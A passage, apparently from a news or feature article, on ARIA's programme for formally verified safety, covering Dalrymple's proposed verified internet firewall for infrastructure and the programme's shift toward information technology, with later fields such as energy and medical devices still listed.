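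Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections over the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use such connections where they once had dedicated wires. The firewall could help protect a power grid without any model of electricity demand or the weather that drives it. The proof would cover which messages get through, but not whether an authorized operator, or an AI system in that role, might overload a line.

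ARIA's reasons for the change of direction include the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the faster feedback available in information technology, so the change is not evidence that explicit models failed in physical fields. But the programme is now concentrating on the field that least resembles weather, and success there would be weak evidence about power grids or biology. ARIA still lists energy, transport and medical devices for later, and Ammann leaves open whether it will hold another call for applications in 2027.
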